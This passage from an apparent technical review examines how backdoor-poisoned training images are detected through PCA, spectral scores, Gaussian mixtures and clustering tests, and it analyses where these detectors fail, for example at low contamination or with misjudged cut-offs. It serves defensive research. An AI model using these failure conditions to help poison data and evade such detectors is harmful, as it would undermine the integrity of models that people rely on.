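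*SCR* (2026), which describes a detector that compares each sample with trusted clean ones, includes a case study that looks like an instance of this problem. The BAAT attack poisoned 10% of one CIFAR-10 class, and the poisoned and clean images overlap in a plot of the first two components. The detector then reconstructs each image's features from clean images of the same class and keeps only the part it can't reconstruct. The two groups are more clearly separated in a plot of these remainders, so the shift was present in the features but hidden by ordinary variation within the class. However, the first plot shows only two components, and a third or fourth might have revealed the poison without the reconstruction.

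The ranking also depends on units. Multiplying one variable by ten multiplies its variance by a hundred, and Chang examined how such scaling moves information between components. The scale of a feature in a neural network is partly arbitrary. The ReLU activation leaves positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, so if a neuron's output is multiplied by ten and the next layer's weights on it are divided by ten, the network still computes the same function, but the principal components of its activations can change completely.

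### The spectral score and its guarantee

Tran and colleagues use a single component, which makes their method the most exposed to a strong natural direction. For each class they compute the first principal component v and give each sample the score

s_i = ( v · (x_i − x̄) )²

The defender deletes the highest-scoring samples, removing 1.5 times the assumed number of poisoned samples because some clean samples may score higher than some poisoned ones. Squaring is necessary because the sign of v is arbitrary, so the defender can't know which side of the mean the poisoned samples are on.

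They also compared v with two ways of ranking images that take less computation, the length of the feature vector and its projection onto a random direction. Poisoned and clean images overlapped substantially in length, and the random direction also failed to separate them, but projecting onto v separated them clearly.

The method comes with a guarantee. Let σ² now be an upper bound on the variance of both groups in every direction, and not just along Δ. Tran and colleagues call the groups spectrally separable if there is a cut-off such that less than a fraction ε of the clean samples lie further than it from the class mean along v, and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned samples lie nearer. Their sufficient condition is

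‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

The proof begins by showing that v must point largely along the shift. The class has variance of at least ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² in the direction of Δ, and v has at least as much, because it is the direction of greatest variance. Variation within the groups can account for no more than σ² of this. The rest has to come from the shift:

ε(1 − ε)(v · Δ)² ≥ ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² − σ²

Under the condition, σ² is at most ε‖Δ‖²/6. For any ε below one half, (v · Δ)² is then at least two thirds of ‖Δ‖², so the two means are at least 2σ/√ε apart along v.

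Few samples lie far from their own group's mean. By Chebyshev's inequality, the fraction more than a distance t away is at most σ²/t², whatever the distribution. At t = σ/√ε, the bound is ε. When the two means are 2σ/√ε apart, a cut-off halfway between them is σ/√ε from each, so it misplaces at most about a fraction ε of each group.

The published proof is not careful enough in that last step. The score measures distance from the class mean, which moves towards the poisoned samples as ε grows, and the proof drops the term for this movement. The argument still barely works at ε = 0.05, but the guarantee is false at ε = 0.4. The condition then requires a shift of 3.9σ, which puts the clean mean 1.5σ from the class mean and the poisoned mean 2.3σ from it. Within the variance bound, two fifths of the clean samples can lie 2.8σ from the class mean while two fifths of the poisoned samples lie only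 1.1σ from it, so any cut-off that removes those poisoned samples also removes those clean ones. The guarantee makes sense only for small contamination, which is the case Tran and colleagues had in mind.

Even for contamination as small as ε = 0.05, the condition requires a large shift, about 11σ long. A version for finite samples replaces the 6 with a 10, which raises the required length to about 14σ, and also requires n to be at least some constant times d log n / ε. For 512 features and 5,000 samples, d log n / ε is about 87,000. The paper doesn't give the constant, so we can't tell whether a class of ordinary size has enough samples.

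Detection can work with much smaller shifts because each step of the proof assumes the worst case. The bound σ² has to cover the variance in the noisiest direction in feature space, even if that direction has nothing to do with the poison. In the earlier example, the natural direction with three times the variance would raise the requirement from 11 to 19 standard deviations along Δ, although it doesn't affect how well the groups are separated along Δ. Chebyshev's inequality is also very conservative. It needs 4.5 standard deviations from the mean to guarantee covering 95% of any distribution, while 2 are enough for a Gaussian. Tran and colleagues call the constants somewhat arbitrary.

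The paper's own experiments do not meet the condition. With 500 poisoned images, ε is 1/11, and the condition requires a shift of 8.1σ. If σ is the clean images' standard deviation along their widest direction, the shift was about 4.0σ for birds and 5.6σ for cats. These ratios are upper limits, because the poisoned images may vary more than the clean ones. The method still missed only 7 of the 500 poisoned planes and none of the poisoned cars.

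Results across their other attacks are similar. They tested 18 backdoors on the main network, each with 250 and with 500 poisoned images. In 30 of the 36 runs, the method missed four poisoned images or fewer. It missed between 7 and 57 in the other six, where the attack success rate before removal was always below 90%. A weakly learned backdoor presumably produces a shorter shift, which is harder for PCA to find. However, the backdoors were all small, fixed marks on CIFAR-10 images, and the method was given the correct count of poisoned images each time.

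More poison strengthens the component but doesn't always improve the score. On CIFAR-10, the decline that Tamang found began well before contamination reached half. A poisoned image outranked a clean one 93% of the time at an ε of 9%, but only 81% of the time at 33%. On chest X-rays, the figure fell from 99% to 89% as poisoning rose from 1% to 10% of the dataset. Both declines occurred while ε(1 − ε) was rising. The likely cause is again the movement of the class mean, which affects the squared score but not the component.

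### How many samples PCA needs

So far we have assumed that the true covariance is known. The defender has to estimate it from n samples, and chance makes the estimated variances unequal even when the true ones are all the same. If the d features are independent and each has variance 1, every true eigenvalue is 1, but for large n and d the sample eigenvalues spread from (1 − √(d/n))² to (1 + √(d/n))², provided n is at least d. With 512 features and 5,000 samples, √(d/n) is 0.32, so they range from 0.46 to 1.74, and some direction will appear to have about 74% more variance than it has. Johnstone and Lu explain that with so many dimensions to search, PCA can find a direction in which the noise happens to line up.

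A real signal has to produce a sample eigenvalue larger than those produced by noise. Statisticians study this problem in the spiked covariance model, where all true eigenvalues are 1 except for a few larger ones. In *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005) proved that the largest sample eigenvalue separates from the rest only if a true eigenvalue exceeds 1 + √(d/n). They proved this for complex-valued Gaussian data and conjectured the same threshold for real data. Baik and Silverstein (2004) proved it for real and non-Gaussian data in *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models*, a preprint released before the first paper was published.

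A poisoned class with unit noise has one such larger eigenvalue, 1 + ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖². For PCA to find the shift, the added variance must therefore satisfy

ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² > √(d/n)

A class made of two groups doesn't quite have the form that Baik and Silverstein's proof assumes, so the threshold is only a guide here. With 512 features and 5,000 samples, the threshold is 0.32. A shift of four standard deviations adds 0.76 at ε = 0.05, which is above the threshold, but only 0.16 at ε = 0.01, which is below it.

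Below the threshold, the first sample component carries almost no information about the shift. As n and d grow, it becomes orthogonal to the true direction, according to *Sparse PCA* (2024). Above the threshold, it points only partly the right way. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) gives the limit of the squared cosine between the estimated direction v̂ and the true direction v. With a for the added variance and γ for d/n, it is

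(v̂ · v)² → (1 − γ/a²) / (1 + γ/a)

The distance between the two group means along the estimated component is the length of the shift times this cosine. The table lists this distance for a shift of 4σ, with 512 features, 5,000 samples and σ = 1.

| ε | Added variance | Variance along Δ | Distance between means along the estimated component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.16 | 1.16 | about 0 |
| 0.02 | 0.31 | 1.31 | about 0 |
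| 0.05 | 0.76 | 1.76 | 3.4 |
| 0.10 | 1.44 | 2.44 | 3.8 |
| 0.20 | 2.56 | 3.56 | 3.9 |

At 2% contamination, the class contains 100 poisoned images, separated from the clean ones by four standard deviations, but PCA still can't find them because the direction that separates the two groups is hard to estimate. Someone who knew that direction could pick out most of the poisoned images with a single cut-off.

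When ε is small, the threshold is roughly √(dn)/‖Δ‖² poisoned samples, or about 100 for a 4σ shift and 25 for an 8σ shift. This number grows with n, so a fixed number of poisoned samples is harder to find in a larger class.

The theory describes the limit of very large n and d, but the formulas are fairly accurate at realistic sizes. Baik and Silverstein simulated 2,000 samples with 1,000 features and true eigenvalues of 3 and 4. The formulas predict sample eigenvalues of 3.75 and 4.67. The simulation gave 3.78 and 4.59 with Gaussian features, and 3.76 and 4.67 with features that were randomly −1 or 1. Near the threshold, a finite sample would show a gradual change instead of the sudden jump in the table.

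The number of features partly depends on how the defender turns the layer's activations into features. Tamang's layer has 128 channels, each with activations at 64 positions in the image, and he treats all 8,192 numbers as separate features. In a class of about 5,000 images, the threshold √(d/n) is then 1.28, and under the unit-noise assumption a 4σ shift would need about 9% contamination to cross it. Averaging each channel over the positions would leave 128 features and lower the threshold to 0.16. But averaging also changes the shift and the noise, and it could hide a trigger that affects only one corner of the image.

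Johnstone and Lu propose another way to reduce d: keep only the variables with the largest sample variances and run PCA on those. In a simulation with 2,048 variables, 1,024 samples and a signal concentrated in a few variables, this cut the average squared error of the estimated component by a factor of about 13. It should help a defender if the trigger acts strongly on a few neurons, but it could discard the affected neurons if they otherwise vary little.

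The main obstacle to using these numbers directly is that they assume unit noise. Real features are correlated and their variances differ widely, so many directions of natural variation may exceed the threshold. Whitening the features with a robust estimate of the clean covariance brings them closer to this assumption.

### How many components to keep

In the example with ε at 0.05, keeping two components instead of one would have preserved the shift. If Δ is at right angles to the natural directions, the defender must keep one more component than there are natural directions with variance above σ² + ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖². The defender knows neither ε nor Δ, so they can't compute this number. Tran and colleagues keep one component, and Tamang's clustering detector keeps ten, as Chen and colleagues did in their comparison with raw pixels.

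Keeping many more components than necessary makes the groups harder to tell apart by distance. Suppose each of the k components has variance σ² within each group, and together they contain the whole 4σ shift. The average squared distance between two samples is then 2kσ² if they belong to the same group and 2kσ² + 16σ² if they don't. These averages are 4σ² and 20σ² with two components, 20σ² and 36σ² with ten, and 1,024σ² and 1,040σ² with 512. With 512 components, the squared distance between two samples of the same group varies by about 64σ² from pair to pair, so a method that relies on distances can hardly detect a difference of 16σ².

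Standard rules for choosing k are designed to find how many components contain more than noise, not how many are needed to keep the shift. A common rule keeps enough components to explain a fixed percentage of the variance, such as 95%. With 512 features of nearly equal variance, it would keep over 400 components.

The broken-stick rule errs in the other direction. It keeps a component only if its share of the variance exceeds the expected length of the corresponding piece of a stick broken at random. With 512 features, the first component needs 1.3% of the total variance. At 20% contamination and unit noise, a 4σ shift is the leading component and is almost perfectly estimated, but it has only about 0.7% of the total, so the rule would discard it. A more basic flaw, which John Spouge points out in a review of *Component retention in principal component analysis with application to cDNA microarray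 data*, is that the rule ignores the amount of data, although more data make a weak signal easier to distinguish from noise.

The upper edge of the noise range, (1 + √(d/n))² times the noise variance, accounts for the amount of data, and a defender could keep every component with variance above it. This is a sensible upper limit on k if the noise variance is known, because components below the edge are mostly noise. But with real features, many natural directions may lie above the edge, and the rule doesn't identify which component contains the poison. It would also have failed on Chang's data, where the defender needs the component with the smallest variance.

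A defender can instead choose directions by how well they reveal groups. *Tandem clustering with invariant coordinate selection* (2022) replaces PCA with a method that can extract components relevant to clustering and gives the same result when the variables are rescaled. But it isn't well suited to high-dimensional data, such as the data a neural network produces. Scrucca's method first fits a Gaussian mixture and then finds the directions along which the fitted groups differ most. On Chang's data, a single direction clearly separates the two groups. This is somewhat circular for a detector, because with thousands of features the defender needs a smaller space before fitting the mixture. The defender could first run PCA with a generous k and then apply Scrucca's method to the retained components, but this can't recover a shift that PCA has removed.

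## Fitting a Gaussian mixture to the projected features

PCA reduces each sample to k numbers. The defender then divides the samples of a class into groups by fitting a Gaussian mixture. This requires estimating the size, centre and spread of each group without knowing which samples belong to it.

### The mixture and the EM algorithm

With two groups, the density of a projected sample z is

p(z) = w₁ N(z; μ₁, Σ₁) + w₂ N(z; μ₂, Σ₂)

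The weights w₁ and w₂ are the shares of the two groups and add up to 1. N is the Gaussian density with mean μ and covariance Σ, where |Σ| stands for the determinant:

N(z; μ, Σ) = exp( −½ (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) ) / √( (2π)^k |Σ| )

If the fit succeeds, one component describes the clean samples and the other the poisoned ones. The weight of the poisoned component then estimates the contamination fraction ε, and the difference between the two component means estimates the part of the shift that PCA kept.

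To find the parameters that make the observed data most probable, the defender maximises the log-likelihood, the sum of log p(z_i) over all samples. No formula gives these parameters directly, because the best means and covariances depend on which samples belong to which group, and vice versa. The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm therefore alternates between estimating the group memberships and updating the means and covariances.

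1. The defender chooses starting values for the weights, means and covariances, often by running k-means and taking the size, mean and covariance of each of its clusters.
2. For every sample i and component j, they compute the probability that the sample belongs to the component under the current values: r_ij = w_j N(z_i; μ_j, Σ_j) / p(z_i).
3. They update the parameters, counting each sample in proportion to its membership. With n_j as the sum of r_ij over all samples, the new weight is n_j/n, the new mean is the average of the z_i weighted by r_ij, and the new covariance is the average of (z_i − μ_j)(z_i − μ_j)ᵀ with the same weights.
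4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until the log-likelihood rises by less than a small tolerance. It never falls from one round to the next.
5. They assign each sample to the component with the highest r_ij.

### Poor solutions and collapsing components

EM converges to a nearby local maximum of the likelihood, which may not be the highest. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Local Maxima in the Likelihood of Gaussian Mixture Models*, proved that bad local maxima exist even for well-separated spherical groups of equal size, and that their likelihood can be arbitrarily worse than the best. The probability that EM reaches a bad solution from random starting values approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of components grows. These results hold for infinitely many samples, so collecting more data wouldn't help.

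The proof needs at least three components, so it doesn't cover a detector that fits two, but it matters to a defender who adds components to allow for natural subgroups in a class. The usual precaution is to run EM from several starting points and keep the solution with the highest likelihood.

That precaution can backfire, because the likelihood is unbounded when the covariances are unrestricted. If one component is centred on a single sample and its spread shrinks towards zero, the density at that sample grows without limit, while the other component still covers the rest of the class. The fit with the highest likelihood is then one in which a component describes a single image. EM is most likely to collapse in this way when a component holds few samples or near-duplicates, and a small poisoned group may contain only a few near-duplicates. Software commonly prevents collapse by adding a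 small constant to the diagonal of each covariance matrix. Giving both components the same covariance also works, but it assumes that poisoned and clean samples vary in the same way.

### Why the projection comes first

A mean in k dimensions has k entries, and a covariance matrix has k(k + 1)/2 distinct entries. A two-component mixture, with one free weight, therefore has k(k + 3) + 1 parameters. That is 131 parameters in 10 dimensions and 263,681 in 512 dimensions, to be estimated from a class of perhaps 5,000 samples.

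The poisoned component is harder to fit than this ratio suggests. At 5% contamination it has 250 samples, which vary in at most 249 directions around their mean. Their covariance matrix in 512 dimensions therefore has no inverse, which the Gaussian density requires. In 10 dimensions, the component's mean and covariance have only 65 parameters to estimate from the same 250 samples.

Using diagonal covariances would reduce the 512-dimensional mixture to 2,049 parameters, but it would ignore all correlation between features within a group. Projection makes this restriction unnecessary, provided PCA has kept the shift.

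### Mixtures and k-means in one dimension

Chen and colleagues preferred k-means to Gaussian mixtures for its speed and accuracy, but the better choice depends on how much poison the class contains. The figures that follow illustrate this with a calculation for an idealised class and are not published results. The class has ε = 0.05 and a shift of 4σ, and the projection reduces each sample to one number. The clean samples are Gaussian around 0 and the poisoned ones around 4σ, both with standard deviation σ.

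A mixture with the correct parameters puts its boundary where a sample is equally likely to come from either group:

x* = ‖Δ‖/2 + (σ²/‖Δ‖) ln( (1 − ε)/ε )

The first term is the midpoint between the means, 2σ. The second moves the boundary towards the smaller group, here by 0.74σ, because a sample at the midpoint is 19 times as likely to be clean as poisoned. In a class of 950 clean and 50 poisoned samples, the boundary at 2.74σ misses about 5 poisoned samples (10%) and wrongly removes about 3 clean ones (0.3%). A cut at the midpoint would miss about 1 poisoned sample and wrongly remove about 22 clean ones.

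Unlike ordinary k-means, a Gaussian mixture gives each sample a probability of belonging to the poisoned component. A defender who thinks missing a poisoned sample is worse than losing a clean one can therefore flag every sample whose probability exceeds 5% instead of 50%, which moves the boundary back to the midpoint.

In practice, the defender has to estimate the parameters, but this matters little if the model is right. With 50 poisoned samples, the estimate of their mean is typically off by about 0.14σ, which shifts the boundary by less than 0.05σ.

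Two-cluster k-means alternates between assigning each sample to the nearer of two centres and moving each centre to the mean of its samples, so the boundary is always halfway between the centres. Suppose the boundary starts at the midpoint, 2σ, which is already a good answer. The 22 clean samples beyond it join the poisoned cluster and pull that cluster's centre from 4σ to about 3.5σ, while the other centre hardly moves. This shifts the boundary to 1.74σ, and the poisoned cluster now has 39 clean samples, which pull its centre further. The boundary moves to 1.56σ, then to 1.4σ, and eventually settles at about 0.6σ. The cluster then contains all 50 poisoned samples and about 257 clean ones, or 27% of the clean samples. It makes up 31% of the class, which is below Tamang's limit of 35%, so his detector would delete all of it.

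The boundary at 0.6σ is the best solution for k-means, which minimizes the squared distances within clusters. It reduces them by 0.96σ² per sample, compared with 0.85σ² for a boundary at the midpoint. The clean group is so large that splitting it reduces these distances more than isolating the poison does. A mixture does not gain from such a split, because its clean component already accounts for the spread of the clean samples, including the few far from the mean. K-means behaves like a mixture whose components must have equal weights and equal, very small spreads, and neither condition suits a small group of poison.

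The table repeats the calculation for other contamination levels, again with a 4σ shift and k-means starting from the midpoint.

| ε | Mixture boundary | Poison missed | Clean removed | k-means boundary | Poison missed | Clean removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.15σ | 20% | 0.1% | 0.09σ | 0% | 46% |
| 0.05 | 2.74σ | 10% | 0.3% | 0.61σ | 0% | 27% |
| 0.10 | 2.55σ | 7% | 0.5% | 1.67σ | 1% | 5% |
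| 0.20 | 2.35σ | 5% | 0.9% | 1.90σ | 2% | 3% |

K-means improves from useless to quite good as contamination rises from 5% to 10%. Chen and colleagues tested it on classes with about 10% to 33% poison, where it should do only slightly worse than a mixture, according to the calculation. That may be why they saw no reason to prefer mixtures.

Experiments on handwritten digits show a similar pattern. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2023), in *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis*, compared activation clustering, which uses k-means, with Cluster Impurity, a detector that fits a Gaussian mixture. They measured the area under the curve of true positives against false positives, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. With a 3×3-pixel trigger and changed labels, they obtained these values:

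| ε | Activation clustering (k-means) | Cluster Impurity (mixture) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.563 | 0.876 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.977 |
| 9.6% | 0.757 | 0.996 |
| 18.6% | 0.997 | 0.985 |

Guo and colleagues likewise attribute the weakness of activation clustering at low contamination to k-means handling clusters of very unequal size poorly. But the two detectors also use different tests to identify the poisoned cluster. Activation clustering compares the clusters' relative sizes, while Cluster Impurity smooths the images and checks whether the network's predictions change. Even with a good clustering method, the defender can still pick the wrong cluster. Cluster Impurity scored only 0.119 at 5% contamination when the trigger was a gradual change in brightness across the whole image, which smoothing doesn't remove.

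### How far apart the groups must be

Theorists have studied how far apart the groups in a Gaussian mixture must be for an algorithm to recover them. In 1999, Sanjoy Dasgupta proved that an efficient algorithm can recover groups whose centres are on the order of √d standard deviations apart, where d is the number of features. For 512 features, √d is about 23. Santosh Vempala and Grant Wang later removed most of this dependence on dimension for spherical groups, which vary equally in all directions. Their algorithm first projects the data onto the leading singular directions, much as PCA does. The separation it needs depends mainly on the number of groups and grows only logarithmically with the amount of data.

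*Sharp optimal recovery in the two-component Gaussian Mixture Model* (2018) later gave the precise threshold below which no method can achieve exact recovery, meaning that every sample ends up in the right group. Above the threshold, an iterative algorithm achieves it within about 3 ln n rounds, or about 25 for 5,000 samples. The result holds for any number of dimensions, and in some cases the threshold would be the same even if the defender knew the centres in advance.

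That case makes the size of the threshold easy to estimate. With two equal groups and known centres, a cut at the midpoint misplaces a fraction of roughly exp(−‖Δ‖²/8σ²) of the samples. Among n samples, the expected number of errors falls below one when

‖Δ‖ > σ √(8 ln n)

For 5,000 samples this is about 8.3σ. A defender rarely needs exact recovery, though, so a much shorter shift can be enough.

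The sharp results for k-means don't apply directly to poisoning either. *Cutoff for exact recovery of Gaussian mixture models* (2020) shows that an efficiently solvable relaxation of k-means reaches the best possible threshold when all groups are the same size. Poison is usually a small part of a class, and in the one-dimensional example ordinary k-means drifts badly at 5% poison.

All these results assume Gaussian groups, but learned features are not Gaussian. After a ReLU activation they are never negative and often exactly zero, so their distributions are skewed. Each principal component is a weighted sum of many features, which tends to make it closer to Gaussian but doesn't guarantee it.

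Heavier tails increase the number of false positives. If the clean samples in the example followed a Laplace distribution with the same variance, 1% of them would lie beyond the boundary at 2.74σ, more than three times as many as under a Gaussian. Skewness is a bigger problem. Two Gaussians fit a single skewed group better than one does, so EM will tend to use the second component for the long tail. In a clean class this produces a spurious second group, and in a poisoned class it can use up the component that should have described the poison. Even if EM finds the solution with the highest likelihood, it may therefore not be the one the defender needs.

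### A mixture fitted to input gradients

Chan and Ong (2019), in *Poison as a Cure*, fitted a two-component mixture in one dimension to input gradients rather than activations. An input gradient measures how much the network's loss, its error relative to a given label, would change if each pixel value changed slightly. For a CIFAR-10 image, the gradient has 3,072 entries, one for each colour channel of each pixel.

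The gradients of poisoned images should be large where the trigger is, because the neurons that respond to the trigger need large weights to override the rest of the image. In a clean image these neurons are inactive, and an inactive ReLU neuron contributes nothing to the gradient. Individual gradients are too noisy to show the trigger, but the first principal component of the gradients across a whole poisoned class visibly resembled it.

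The detector scales every gradient in a class to length 1, projects it onto this component and fits the mixture to the resulting values. The values for clean images cluster around zero, while those for poisoned images lie away from it. The detector labels the smaller cluster as poisoned.

Chan and Ong tested 18 backdoors on CIFAR-10, using nine pairs of classes and two kinds of trigger, a faint image laid over the whole picture and a single altered pixel. In each case they relabelled 500 images from one class as another, so ε was about 9%. The table compares their detector with activation clustering. The averages are over the nine pairs, and the last column gives the share of clean images in the target class that each method flagged.

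| Trigger | Method | Poison caught, average | Poison caught, range | Clean images flagged, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlaid image | Gradients and mixture | 93% | 87–96% | 0.8% |
| Overlaid image | Activation clustering | 61% | 6–96% | 28% |
| Single pixel | Gradients and mixture | 95% | 84–100% | 0.8% |
| Single pixel | Activation clustering | 75% | 25–97% | 25% |

Chan and Ong suggest that activation clustering did badly because CIFAR-10 classes such as cats and dogs look alike, which would bring the activations of poisoned and clean images closer together. The drift of k-means could also explain part of the result. When they added ships with an overlaid image to the frog class, activation clustering caught 96% of the poison but also flagged 27% of the clean images. The one-dimensional calculation gives almost the same result for a 3σ shift at 9% contamination, where k-means would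 put 99% of the poison and 25% of the clean samples in one cluster. In other cases the clusters clearly reflected something else. When cats were added to the horse class, activation clustering caught 6% of the poison and flagged 41% of the clean images.

The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the better result came from the gradients or the mixture. Running k-means on the gradients, or fitting a mixture to the activations, would have answered this.

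The high detection rates also depend on knowing which class the poisoned images came from, because the defender has to choose a label when computing the loss. Using the target class, the detector caught on average 78% of the poison for overlaid images and 86% for single pixels. The higher rates in the table come from using the original class. Chan and Ong identify the original class by trying every label and choosing the one that gives the suspected poison the largest average projection, which was correct in all 18 cases.

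The defender first has to find the target class. The method fits two components to every class and measures the Wasserstein distance between the resulting clusters, which is the average distance the points of one cluster would have to move to turn it into the other. A clean class should split into two similar halves, so the class with the largest distance is the suspect. The method also identified the target class correctly in all 18 cases, usually by a wide margin.

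However, the margin was tiny when cars with an overlaid image carried the label "dog". The distance was 0.00365 for dogs and 0.00360 for the highest clean class. The defender also needs a cut-off to decide whether there is any poison, and Chan and Ong propose dividing the largest distance by the average of the others. For dogs this ratio is 1.42. Without the dogs, the highest of the nine clean classes would have a ratio of 1.47, so a cut-off low enough to catch this attack would raise a false alarm on clean data.

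The paper supports the method with two theorems, but both are weaker than they appear. In one, the trigger's signal is the leading direction for any amount of poison, however small, but only because the theorem assumes noise of equal strength in all directions, which rules out a strong natural direction. The other bounds the number of misclassified samples. Its proof treats each sample's projection as equal to its expected value, so the bound accounts for errors in estimating the direction but not for overlap between the groups. The bound also requires every gradient to have length 1, which limits the length of the trigger's signal, yet the paper illustrates the bound by letting that length grow without limit.

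Chan and Ong restore the original labels of the images they find instead of deleting them. They also add the extracted trigger signal to images of the other classes and continue training for one epoch, a single pass through the data. For single-pixel triggers, this left an average attack success rate of 2.5%. Removing images by their spectral score left 2.0%, although that method requires an estimate of the amount of poison beforehand.

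### A mixture fitted to raw images

*FL-PBM*, the method for federated learning published in March 2026, fits a two-component mixture to one class at a time. It runs on the machine of every participant, or client, in a protected environment the client can't alter, so even a malicious client's data go through it.

For each class, the client first adds its own harmless pattern to the images to provide a baseline. It then applies PCA, fits the mixture and treats the larger cluster as clean, but accepts the result only if the average silhouette coefficient exceeds 0.9. It excludes the smaller cluster from training. It also looks for images in the larger cluster that lie close to the smaller cluster's centre, and blurs the regions where the excluded images vary most in the same way.

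The experiments use the ten largest classes of two road-sign datasets, one German and one Belgian. The trigger is a half-transparent triangle with 5-pixel sides in a corner of the image. In each round, 30% of the clients are malicious, and each poisons between 30% and 70% of its images from a source class. Training lasts 200 rounds with LeNet-5, a small network. The eight settings combine the two datasets, one or several triggers, and clients with the same or different mixes of classes.

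Without a defence, the attack success rate was typically around 90% or higher. With *FL-PBM*, it ended at about 5% or less in every setting. The two other defences, one that prunes weak connections in the network and one that gives suspicious clients less weight in the shared model, left considerably higher rates overall. Accuracy on clean images ended between 93% and 97% when all clients had the same mix of classes, and between 86% and 90% when they didn't.

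These results are good, but they provide little evidence about clustering learned features, because the method doesn't use any. According to its equations, it computes the covariance of the images themselves, and the paper mentions features from pre-trained models only as future work. Tran and colleagues found that the signal of a trigger is weak in raw photographs.

The amount of poison may explain why raw images were enough here. Suppose a malicious client has 150 images of each class, as in the German dataset with equal mixes. If it relabels 30% to 70% of one class as the target class after poisoning them, 45 to 105 poisoned images join the 150 clean ones, and ε is between 23% and 41%. Chen and colleagues found that clustering raw digits worked much better at 33% contamination than at 10%. A small client also makes it easier for poison to become the majority. With unequal mixes, a client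 could have 200 images of the source class and 100 of the target class. Poisoning 70% of the source class would then put 140 poisoned images next to 100 clean ones, and treating the larger cluster as clean would keep the poison.

A weak signal is unlikely to meet the silhouette requirement. In two dimensions, as in the paper's blurring step, two samples from the same round Gaussian group are on average 1.8σ apart. For an average silhouette of 0.9, samples must be about ten times as far from the other group as from their own, so the centres have to be about 18σ apart. A mixture can separate groups well when they are 4σ apart in one dimension, but their silhouette would be only about 0.7. Poisoned classes in the experiments of Chen and colleagues scored between 0.09 and 0.33, but those experiments used ten independent components, and scores tend to be lower in such a space. The paper doesn't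 report how often a class passed the test or what happens to a class that fails.

The harmless pattern is also puzzling, because if the client adds the same pattern to every image of a class, all the images shift by the same amount and subtracting the mean cancels the shift. The principal components and the clusters don't change. The pattern could change the result if it replaced or covered some pixels, but then it would reduce the variation in those pixels, including any caused by a trigger underneath.

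*FL-PBM* reports only clean accuracy and attack success, not how many poisoned images the mixture caught or how many clean ones it removed. It never tests the clustering without the blurring, so either could be responsible for most of the protection. The experimental set-up also describes attacks with several target classes, but the results cover only attacks with a single one.

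## Telling a poisoned cluster from natural variation

A two-component fit splits a class into two clusters even if the class is clean, so before deleting anything, the defender has to decide whether either cluster is poisoned and, if so, which one. Chen and colleagues proposed three tests, based on the relative size of the clusters, their silhouette score, and the result of retraining the network without one of them. They tried all three on ten classes of digits, road signs and film reviews, each in a clean and a poisoned version. Poison made up 15% of most poisoned classes, but 30% of the warning signs and about 10% of the negative reviews. The table shows the k-means results.

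| Class | Smaller cluster, clean | Smaller cluster, poisoned | Silhouette, clean | Silhouette, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 0 | 47% | 15% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Digit 1 | 42% | 15% | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Digit 2 | 43% | 15% | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Digit 3 | 44% | 15% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Digit 4 | 30% | 15% | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Digit 5 | 37% | 15% | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Digits 7, 8 and 9 merged | 30% | 15% | 0.11 | 0.15 |
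| Speed limit signs | 37% | 15% | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Warning signs | 45% | 29% | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Negative reviews | 44% | 9% | 0.07 | 0.30 |

### Relative size

The simplest test uses only cluster sizes. The defender decides on the largest share of a class that an attacker could have poisoned, and deletes any cluster no larger than that. This assumes that poison forms a small cluster of its own and that a clean class splits roughly in half.

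In these experiments, the smaller cluster's share of a poisoned class closely matched the share of poison. The clean classes split less regularly, and two of them, the 4s and the merged digits, split 70/30, almost the same as the poisoned warning signs at 71/29. A detector that flags a class when its smaller cluster falls below a set limit would have classified all twenty cases correctly only with a limit between 29% and 30%. Tamang's detector uses a limit of 35%, so it would have deleted 30% of the clean 4s and 30% of the clean merged digits.

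K-means can split a clean class unevenly. It halves a symmetric distribution, but features after a ReLU activation are skewed. If the clean samples followed an exponential distribution along the main direction, the smaller cluster would hold only 20% of them.

The test also depends on the clustering. When poison is scarce, k-means may not isolate it, and the size of the smaller cluster is then weak evidence about ε. When there is too much poison, the rule can remove clean data instead. In a balanced dataset with a hundred classes, poison equal to 5% of the dataset makes up 83% of the target class. A defender with a 35% limit would delete the clean 17% and keep the poison.

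### The silhouette score

The silhouette score, used earlier to compare triggers, has a simple formula when there are two clusters. For sample i, let a_i be its average distance to the other samples in its cluster, and b_i its average distance to the samples in the other cluster. Then

s_i = (b_i − a_i) / max(a_i, b_i)

and the score of the class is the average of s_i over all its samples. The defender treats a class with a high score as poisoned and deletes the smaller cluster, assuming that poison makes up less than half of the class.

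Chen and colleagues suggest a cut-off between 0.10 and 0.15, but the scores of their poisoned classes, from 0.09 to 0.33, overlap those of the clean ones, from 0.07 to 0.11. A cut-off of 0.10 would flag three clean classes and miss the poisoned warning signs. Raising it to 0.15 would flag no clean class but would miss three poisoned ones, and a fourth scored exactly 0.15. Comparing each class with a trusted clean copy would help, because the poisoned version scored higher in nine of the ten cases. The exception was the warning signs, which scored 0.09 in both versions even though k-means had separated their poisoned samples without error.

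The cut-off doesn't carry over to other data. In *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020) trained networks on clean CIFAR-10 images and recorded the highest silhouette score of any class. It reached 0.52 for a wide residual network, 0.29 for a compact one, 0.24 for DenseNet and 0.23 for MobileNetV2. A cut-off of 0.15 would have raised a false alarm on every architecture. The highest score also varied when the same network was retrained, ranging from 0.35 to 0.51 across six clean versions of the wide network.

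They then set the cut-off for the wide network at 0.52, high enough to avoid false alarms, and missed more than half of 18 attacks. In two of the missed attacks, the clustering had still separated the poison, with 98.3% of it in a cluster that contained no clean images.

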